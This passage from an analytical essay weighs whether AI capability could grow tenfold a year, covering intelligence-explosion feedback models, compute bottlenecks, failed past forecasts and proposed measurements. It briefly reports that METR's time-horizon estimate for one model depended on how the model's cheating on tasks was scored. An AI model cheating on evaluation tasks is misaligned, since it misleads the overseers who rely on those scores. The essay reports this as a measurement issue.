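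The estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli points out that the input ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did so 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's model is built quite differently from that of Cunningham and colleagues, but its result depends on the same uncertain growth rate.

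The capability result seems less certain than a value of 3.45 would imply. The calculation assumes that METR's tasks are representative of the work in an AI lab, and it counts a task as automated once AI succeeds half the time. If a lab has to check every result to catch the failures, it has not saved all of that labour. Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, despite naming it as one of the biggest potential obstacles.

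### Too few chips for the experiments

How much experiment compute limits the loop depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists describe this with a formula in which *L* is research labour, human or AI, *E* is experiment compute, and *a* is the weight on labour:

$$R = \left[a\,L^{\rho} + (1-a)\,E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, is low if labour is almost useless without more experiments and high if clever researchers can manage with few. Suppose a lab's compute stays fixed, labour has a weight of one third, and AI suddenly provides far more labour:

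| *σ* | Research effort with 100× the labour | With 10,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 1 | 4.6× | 22× |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 16× | 1,156× |

If *σ* is 0.5, adding AI researchers can raise a lab's research effort by at most half, however many it adds, but if *σ* is 2, the lab gains enormously from them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and the estimates range from no substitution between labour and compute to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

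It is still unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the final training runs. If researchers can keep testing ideas on small models, a fixed stock of chips will support as many experiments next year as it does now. But if a useful test has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the final run, the same chips will support only a tenth as many tests when final runs are ten times larger. Small tests can miss scale-dependent improvements like those Gundlach and colleagues found, which is a reason to worry that experiments will have to grow.

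The estimated return to research depends heavily on how research effort is measured. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson reached their favourable verdict on the loop by counting only researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also counted compute, giving it a weight of about two thirds. That leaves labour a weight of about one third, so multiplying it by eight only doubles research effort if compute stays fixed. This weighting cuts the effective return about threefold, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to find out how much compute matters.

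AI could get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal. But there is also evidence that agents run out of good ideas quickly. In a METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, an agent trying to speed up the training of a small language model found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence of how a newer model would do.

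### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Better algorithms may also be worth little until a lab has enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until *T* increases as well. Automated researchers could then make one large leap and afterwards have to wait for chips.

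Most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed also depended on scale. But labs may have found scale-dependent algorithms because their compute was growing. A company that expects five times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that help only at this year's scale, while AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible without more compute, if research shifts toward methods that work at a fixed scale.

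Data could similarly become a limit once labs have filtered the existing web text as well as they can. Reinforcement learning tasks are more promising because AI can help design them and because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

Companies can also escape these limits by buying more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which leads to better AI. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth can become explosive if this economic loop and the technological one together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would do so alone. Such growth would depend on factories, power plants and local consent, so it would probably be slower than growth from software alone. According to figures Cunningham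 and colleagues cite from The Economist, opposition and other obstacles have led to the cancellation of $85 billion of American data centre projects in three years.

### Accelerations that run out

The loop's strength might not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it 100 times cheaper reduces the total to $50.5 million. Because the other process still costs $50 million, overall efficiency can never more than double. Progress would speed up while the cost of the first process was falling, then stall until AI could improve the other one.

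Some improvements, such as fitting software to chips, also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations *growth spurts* and think they are likely, because AI is bound to be better at some parts of the work than others. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

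The doubled pace at Anthropic could be a temporary speedup, which would look the same as a lasting one at first. METR's headline number isn't enough to distinguish them, but a breakdown of the improvements by type would help. If most of the improvements came from faster code, the speedup would probably end soon. A steady supply of better learning methods would be harder to explain as temporary.

The time each trip around the loop takes also limits growth. In the simplest equations, a new discovery starts to help with the next one immediately, so a loop with a constant strength above 1 reaches infinite capability by a definite date. A real lab has to train the new model, test it and put it to work before it can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can't become infinite by a definite date unless the time per trip rapidly approaches zero. If each trip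 took three months and brought gains of 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, AI would be 1,024 times better after a year. Growth like this is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. So a minimum training time rules out a literal singularity, but it doesn't rule out tenfold improvement every year.

### Gains that stay where they are easy to check

The feedback loop only needs AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from *broad* ones, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities rose at an ordinary pace.

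Whether an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency spreads to broad capabilities depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to them, and on how that changes over time. In the original form of the condition, a 1% increase in existing efficiency has to increase discoveries by more than 1% in total, which means an elasticity above 1. Suppose the elasticity is 1.1, so algorithms accelerate, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes later gains 0.2% less useful for broad tasks, perhaps because those tasks need data that nobody has collected. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their growth slows down even as algorithms improve ever faster.

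Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably cover programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answers, and perhaps areas such as computational chemistry. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show whether the acceleration extends beyond these areas, because it applies only to well-specified tasks.

Faster progress in a few areas could spread to others. An AI that works only to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help with many tasks that have no answer key. Until then, AI research could speed up enough to satisfy the pace reading on mathematics and coding benchmarks, while useful work in most other jobs grows much less than tenfold a year.

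## Why earlier extrapolations of AI progress failed

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, but growth fell far below that rate soon afterwards. Some forecasts of what AI can do have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, while many forecasters gave low odds to test scores that models later reached.

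### The tenfold trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered about fifteen well-known systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, and the largest was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations needed for training directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed share of capacity in use, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 *petaflop/s-days*, a unit of roughly 10²⁰ operations. A straight line through the logarithms of all these estimates gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold growth a year. (OpenAI's original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, said 3.5 months.)

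The measurement holds up. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly 320,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.3 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be accurate within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error in the total growth would only change the doubling time to 3.1 or 3.7 months. A fit to 31 systems from the same years also gives a doubling time of 3.7 months.

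OpenAI warned that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop soon. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out what that would cost. Training compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of a computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. If *d* is the number of years the price takes to fall tenfold, the cost of the largest run grows tenfold every

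$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{0.97} - \frac{1}{d}} \text{ years}$$

This means the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey's own range is 1.1 to 1.4 years, because his footnote treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase in computing as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. This puts his projected end dates a few months too late.) He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and guessed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. At that rate, companies would reach the limit in about four years, and a government willing to spend 1% of American GDP would reach its limit a year or so later. Even with much cheaper specialised chips, Carey thought the trend could last ten years at most.

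### Why it broke so early

The trend ended long before anyone reached those limits. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept growing at the old rate after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of 2020 would have taken about a million petaflop/s-days. According to *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before.

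Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, give a different date for the end of the trend. They say the old doubling time held more or less until GPT-3, which they estimate was only about 5.5 times below the trend. Their line predicts 20,000 petaflop/s-days for mid-2020, which implies that in 2017 it was about 50 times below AlphaGo Zero. The trend ended in 2018 if AlphaGo Zero was a normal point on it, and around 2020 if DeepMind had spent unusually heavily on a single project. A point that far above the others at the end of the data can also make a fitted line too steep.

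The extrapolation more likely failed because OpenAI had measured a one-time gain from using more chips at once. Most systems used one to eight chips between 2012 and 2014, and large ones used 10 to 100 over the next two years. After that, new methods let developers spread training over many more. Going from a handful of chips to hundreds costs little if a company already owns them, but once training fills a large cluster, the next tenfold increase requires a much larger purchase. Developers hadn't run out of money, since Lohn and Musser think GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, a tiny fraction of Carey's $20 billion.

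The cost would have stopped the trend soon anyway. Lohn and Musser calculated that a training run that kept to the trend would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. They also expected chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating so many chips to slow growth.

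Over the whole decade from 2012 to early 2022, training compute doubled every 5.7 months. It grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the four- to fivefold growth usually quoted today. Eight years at OpenAI's faster rate would have produced training runs 800 to 5,000 times larger than eight years at four- to fivefold a year.

AI kept improving after the growth trend in compute ended. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, yet it could write passable computer code without being specifically trained to do so. Developers can get better results by using the same compute for something more valuable or by finding better algorithms, so a failed forecast about one input is weak evidence about results.

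### Musk's forecast for 2025

In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. He had previously expected this level of AI in 2029 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He hedged in the same interview, saying "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), and also said that the electricity supply was holding AI back.

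Musk has since changed his predicted date. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by 2027 at the latest (Euronews, 2026). *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media* (Marcus, 2026) compares the 2024 forecast with one from 31 August 2026. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) describes another forecast, made that September.

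| When Musk said it | What AI would be | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | smarter than any human | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | better than humans in all fields | end of 2027 or 2028 |

The April 2024 forecast set a deadline 20 months away, at the end of 2025. "Smarter" is vague enough to argue about, since today's models can solve famous mathematical problems and still fail at ordinary office jobs, but hardly anyone would say that AI had surpassed every human in general ability by then. At the end of August 2026, the deadline was still 16 months away, although the newer forecast leaves out physical work.

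According to Marcus, a longtime critic who twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, Musk based his 2024 prediction on the computers coming online for AI, which he said were increasing at least tenfold a year, and on many breakthroughs in software. He was treating growth in hardware as growth in intelligence. By the rule of thumb he offered in 2025, ten times the compute only doubles intelligence, so twenty months of tenfold yearly growth would multiply hardware by 46 and intelligence by 3.2.

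The hardware figure was probably too high as well. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 7.3-fold in 20 months. Under Musk's rule, that would make AI 1.8 times as intelligent. The rule doesn't include how far below humans AI was in April 2024, so we can't use it to work out whether that increase was enough to overtake every human.

### Forecasts that were too low

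In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

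Cotra had mostly used the long-run trend, with a small allowance for the faster growth of recent years. Starting from Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, METR's various trends lead to very different horizons by the end of 2026:

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 110 hours |

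Changing only the start date of the trend turns Cotra's first forecast into her second. A forecaster who wants a fast or slow trend can nearly always find a start date that gives one, and even an honest forecaster has to pick a date. The same problem affects estimates of when Anthropic's progress sped up.

It's also hard to say whether Cotra's first forecast has failed. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, and only half the 24 hours she had predicted for December. METR later estimated 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, still below her forecast. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. Cotra had expected this kind of uncertainty. Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so METR had too few hard tasks left to show which forecasts were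 right.

The time horizon may also measure something different as it gets longer. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour task between them, but routinely split projects that take months. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any length. Measured horizons could then rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability. Lewis argues that it is also implausible to treat capability as proportional to the time horizon, because the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5.

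Cotra's was one person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked predictions from a tournament whose participants included AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Participants had predicted the best models' scores by June 2025 on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The specialists had assigned probabilities of just 21%, 25% and 44%, respectively, to the scores that models achieved. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25% across the tournament's AI questions, and the superforecasters gave them less than 10%.

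Unlikely things do happen, and these questions aren't independent. One unexpectedly good method can raise all three scores, so this is closer to one large miss than to several separate ones. Still, the forecasts missed in the same direction on every test, and the people with the best general forecasting record did worst.

Another tournament, on the forecasting site Metaculus, had more mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds no bias across all the questions together. But participants underestimated progress on benchmarks even though, like OpenAI, they overestimated growth in compute. They also overestimated growth in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators.

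One possible reason is that developers target well-known benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure. A forecaster who underestimates the scores may still have judged the usefulness of AI quite well. This can't be the only reason, because forecasters have also underestimated revenue. In a survey about 2025, they predicted only about half the combined revenue that leading AI companies went on to earn. They overestimated progress on some benchmarks that year, though Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of it.

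### AI 2027 against the record

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the group's review of its own forecasts, finds that the 80% time horizon on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation grew more slowly than predicted.

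Overall, the quantitative measures moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, developments the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive around mid-2029. The scenario's dates would be wrong, but progress would still be extremely fast.

Naam is harsher, arguing that real AI research is harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. He compares measured progress with both METR and AI 2027 in a section titled "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027". His strongest evidence is about research itself. For example, OpenAI's token use grew enormously, but the number of experiments it ran grew much less.

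*AI 2027* partly agrees. It accepts that AI's contribution to research is behind its schedule. But in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one co-author objects to a chart that could give the impression that this contribution had grown only 17% as fast as expected. The estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 had been revised down, so by the end of that year the contribution had reached only about the level originally assumed for the start of the scenario. On this view, it has grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower starting point.

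Both sides can therefore be right about what they measure. Time horizons grew almost as the corrected model predicted, but AI's help to researchers lagged behind, so anyone who used time horizons to forecast that help would have overestimated it. However, a late start is a smaller problem for a forecast than a wrong growth rate, because it only delays the outcome.

The good match on time horizons is also weaker support for the scenario than it looks. Its authors allowed for doublings that come sooner and sooner, and such a curve is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth at first. In this invented example, both start with a doubling time of four months, and on the accelerating curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

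| Time since the start | Steady doubling | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8× | 10× |
| 2 years | 64× | 415× |
| 3 years | 512× | 3.8 million× |

After a year, the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so results from 2025 could confirm that growth was fast but couldn't test the acceleration that leads to superintelligence in the scenario.

Developments in 2026 have favoured the scenario. That spring the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. One of the scenario's authors also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks AI needs to automate coding, from three years of human work to one. With a doubling time of 129 days, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about seven months. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic came after Naam's essay and fits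 the scenario better than Naam's reading.

### What slower compute growth would do

Forecasts that assume compute will keep growing at its present rate may be the next to fail. METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of those horizons somewhat, though extra work on algorithms will make up part of the loss. It adds that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the exact length of today's horizons. OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a month. AI would reach a month-long horizon in late 2029 if each doubling took 218 days, or in the autumn of 2027 if each took 129.

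In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of a lab's research compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. This holds only if a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. Their comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models broadly supports that assumption. Straight lines fit the results well on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.95 after an adjustment for how well developers had balanced model size and training data), and ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the trend flattened slightly for the largest models, and two model families are a small sample.

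Under OpenAI's own projections of slower compute growth, some milestones slip much further than others:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after it begins. If larger training runs also bring smaller and smaller gains, as the slight flattening suggests, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

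In the model, compute is the only limit on research, so self-sustaining acceleration is impossible. If human researchers are added, halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation has OpenAI's staff growing only about 1.6-fold a year. If AI multiplied research labour much faster, and labs could make progress without many more experiments, the delays would be far shorter.

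Growth in the leading labs' compute budgets hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These labs don't yet use most of the world's AI chips, so their demand can grow faster than total supply for now, but eventually supply has to grow just as fast. Total capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year, and building computing capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach nearly $27 trillion in three years, close to the size of the American economy.

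Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in stages and check each time whether the last investment paid off. Growth can therefore slow well before the money runs out, as it did after 2018.

### How much this should count against a tenfold claim

The failure of OpenAI's trend is a good reason to doubt that any tenfold input trend will last for many years, but effective compute could still be growing tenfold a year now. OpenAI's figure was for training compute alone, whereas effective compute can grow tenfold with only four- or fivefold growth in training compute if better algorithms supply the rest. A forecast can also be right about this year and badly wrong about later ones. If the true rate is 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold forecast is off by a factor of 2.2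 after one year, 11 after three and 54 after five.

For the output reading, the record is much less discouraging. Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, and METR's time horizons have kept growing at least as fast as the long-run trend. Extending the curves would have predicted test scores better than dismissing every steep curve because Musk's predicted dates keep slipping.

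Past forecasts provide very little evidence about whether AI progress could accelerate sharply. Most of them extended existing growth. *AI 2027* does predict a great acceleration, but the years in which its forecast clearly departs from ordinary exponential growth have not yet arrived. These cases are also famous partly because they went wrong or caused surprise, so they can't show how often AI forecasts fail in general.

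## What evidence would support a tenfold claim

New measurements could settle whether AI improves tenfold a year, which past forecasts can't do. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what to measure, when to start and which result would refute the claim. Otherwise people can choose a favourable start date or metric after seeing the results.

### Testing the inputs

A developer could test the input reading by working out how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's best model. If that amount is less than ten times the compute of last year's model, the claim fails for that year.

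Nobody would pay for such a large training run just to measure progress, so the lab would train the old design at several smaller sizes and extrapolate. If the extrapolation could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, a result of 12 could mean a true value anywhere from 8 to 18. Measuring over a longer period gives a more precise yearly rate. Three years of tenfold annual growth should give a factor of 1,000, and the same error in that total would change the yearly rate by only about 14%.

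Outsiders also need to know how much compute the new model took, so they can tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the training compute, including post-training, of models released since 2024, and for efficiency estimates at several scales.

The lack of these figures already causes confusion. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzed the jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If extra compute produced the jump, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's overall acceleration, but it relied on internal data that the public can't see.

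### Testing the output

If "ten times better" means ten times the output, testing the claim requires a measure with a true zero, such as the hours people would need to do the work that AI completes. An independent group could collect real projects from several occupations, pay people to do them, record their hours and keep the projects secret. Each year, the group would give the best model the same budget and add up the human hours for every project whose result experts accepted. The claim would fail if the total grew less than tenfold from one year to the next.

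The collection has to be large enough to show tenfold growth. If it contains 10,000 hours of work and today's best model already completes 2,000, the total completed can grow at most fivefold. At $100 an hour, having people do every project once would cost $1 million, which an industry this size can afford. The group would also have to fix the mix of short and long projects, because a few very long ones could dominate the total, and decide how to score cheating.

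METR's current collection has too few long tasks to test a tenfold claim, as the title of The Decoder's article *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* suggests. In the same article, Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity firm, says three weeks of analysis with leading models matched a year of manual attempts to break into systems, with broader coverage. That is about 17 times as fast, but it compares AI with people. The firm would have to repeat the comparison with later models to measure how much AI improves in a year.

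Revenue also has a true zero. Todd argues that prices probably understate the value of AI, because companies compete fiercely with models that anyone can download. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of total value, and revenue growth could also mislead if the share of that value that companies capture changes.

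Effects on the wider economy are still hard to detect. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI's contribution could still be growing tenfold a year from a tiny base, and a survey like this couldn't detect a rise from, say, 0.01% to 0.1%.

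### Testing the pace

The pace reading predicts growth far beyond what present tests can measure. If the time horizon used to double every seven months, ten years contain about 17 doublings, and fitting them into one year gives

$$2^{120/7} \approx 145{,}000$$

A horizon of 17.4 hours, METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview, would grow to about 2.5 million hours, or more than 1,200 years of full-time work. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. With the more recent doubling time of 129 days, the predicted growth exceeds 300 million-fold, so anyone making the claim has to say which earlier years are the baseline.

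A shorter test is much more practical:

| Time since the start | Growth at the old pace | Growth at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 2.7× |
| 3 months | 1.3× | 20× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 380× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 145,000× |

Three months would be enough to tell the two apart if the test could measure a 20-fold increase. Researchers could use skills at which AI is still weak, such as operating a computer by sight. A 20-minute horizon would grow to about six and a half hours, which METR's methods can measure. But developers can make quick gains on a single skill by training for it, so the test should cover several skills chosen in advance.

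In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, tripling the speed would mean 1,000-fold growth a year. A tenfold acceleration is less likely still, since growth can't become ten times as fast without first becoming three times as fast.

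These forecasts may now be too low, because METR has since found that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. The finding surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, the finding covers only one company, so it doesn't settle the panel's question.

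### Showing that AI caused the growth

Developers could pass any of these tests by buying chips and hiring people. To find out whether AI's own contribution keeps progress accelerating, a company could give a research team a fixed number of staff and chips and record how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes. Successive doublings that took six, five and then four months would indicate self-sustaining acceleration, while doublings that took six, seven and then nine months would indicate that the feedback from AI was fading.

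The result depends on which AI models the team uses. If it gets new models from the rest of the company, it benefits from the company's growing supply of chips, and the experiment only shows whether better models speed up research. To test whether the loop sustains itself, the team would have to use models it had trained on its own fixed supply of chips and avoid copying discoveries from elsewhere.

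### Comparing two AI models in a randomised trial

Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A company could randomly assign an older or a newer model to each research project. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid the problem that stopped METR from repeating its earlier one.

The two models need to be far enough apart on the ECI to show whether the loop can sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it does if each ECI point adds about 15% to research effort, but they estimate from staff reports that each point adds roughly 9%. Those two rates would be hard to distinguish if the models were only one point apart. With a five-point gap, the newer model would have to multiply research effort by 2.2 for the loop to sustain itself, while the 9% estimate implies a multiple of 1.5.

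Those factors apply to total research effort. If people's work accounts for only half of that effort and experiment compute stays fixed, the newer model must make researchers about 4.7 times as productive as the older one does. The trial should also count research results that experts accept, rather than code or experiments.

### Do the gains outlast the easy improvements?

METR's July 2026 study of the *expenditure horizon* is useful here because it measures how well agents optimise something as spending rises. The study included the agent that stalled after a few thousand dollars of work on NanoGPT, a small language model.

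Researchers could track the level of spending at which an extra dollar starts to achieve more when spent on people than on agents. If that level rose from $3,000 to $30,000 and then to $300,000 with successive models, agents would be getting better at finding the hard improvements. If it stayed near $3,000, newer models would only be finding the easy improvements sooner.

Outsiders can look for a similar pattern in public records without a company's permission. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, examines how often people have made discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time. But such records can't separate the effect of better models from that of more people using them.

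### Varying researchers and chips separately

AI developers could test whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, much as Ho and Whitfill proposed in November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

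Doubling the number of researchers may reveal surprisingly little, though. The table uses the same formula for research effort as before, with a weight of one third on labour and a fixed amount of compute:

| How well labour replaces experiments | 2× the labour | 10× the labour | 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.20× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 1.26× | 2.2× | 4.6× |
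| Well (*σ* = 2) | 1.30× | 3.0× | 16× |

A manager can't reliably tell a 20% improvement from a 30% one, but the differences in outcome are much larger with 100 times the labour. A lab could never hire enough people to run an experiment at that scale, but it could use AI agents instead. If the agents are good enough to stand in for researchers, using them makes the experiment more informative as well as cheaper.

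### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that they think companies could measure and share without running experiments:

| What companies could publish | What it would help estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of recent models, including post-training | how fast algorithms improve | few figures since 2024 |
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI | how fast research effort grows | rough estimates for staff and experiments, almost nothing on running AI |
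| Staff by seniority and role | growth in research labour | total headcount |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | AI's direct contribution | staff surveys and counts of code |
| Results per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | where AI is better than people | benchmark results |

A company's spending can indicate how much AI contributes to its research. If the company divides its budget sensibly and spends 10% of it on running AI for research, then 1% more of that AI should add about 0.1% to research effort. If the company divides its budget badly, the 10% only shows how useful its managers believe AI to be.

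Total spending also has to be adjusted for changing prices. Suppose a research budget triples, with half going to wages that have risen 20% and half to computing that has become a third cheaper. Average input prices have fallen about 11%, so research effort has grown nearly 3.4-fold. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their own price index along with their spending, because no existing index fits AI research.

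*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes metrics for tracking how far companies have automated their research. Such metrics can lag behind what AI can do, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in jobs that AI could already do at the same cost. They also can't show by themselves that AI progress is accelerating.

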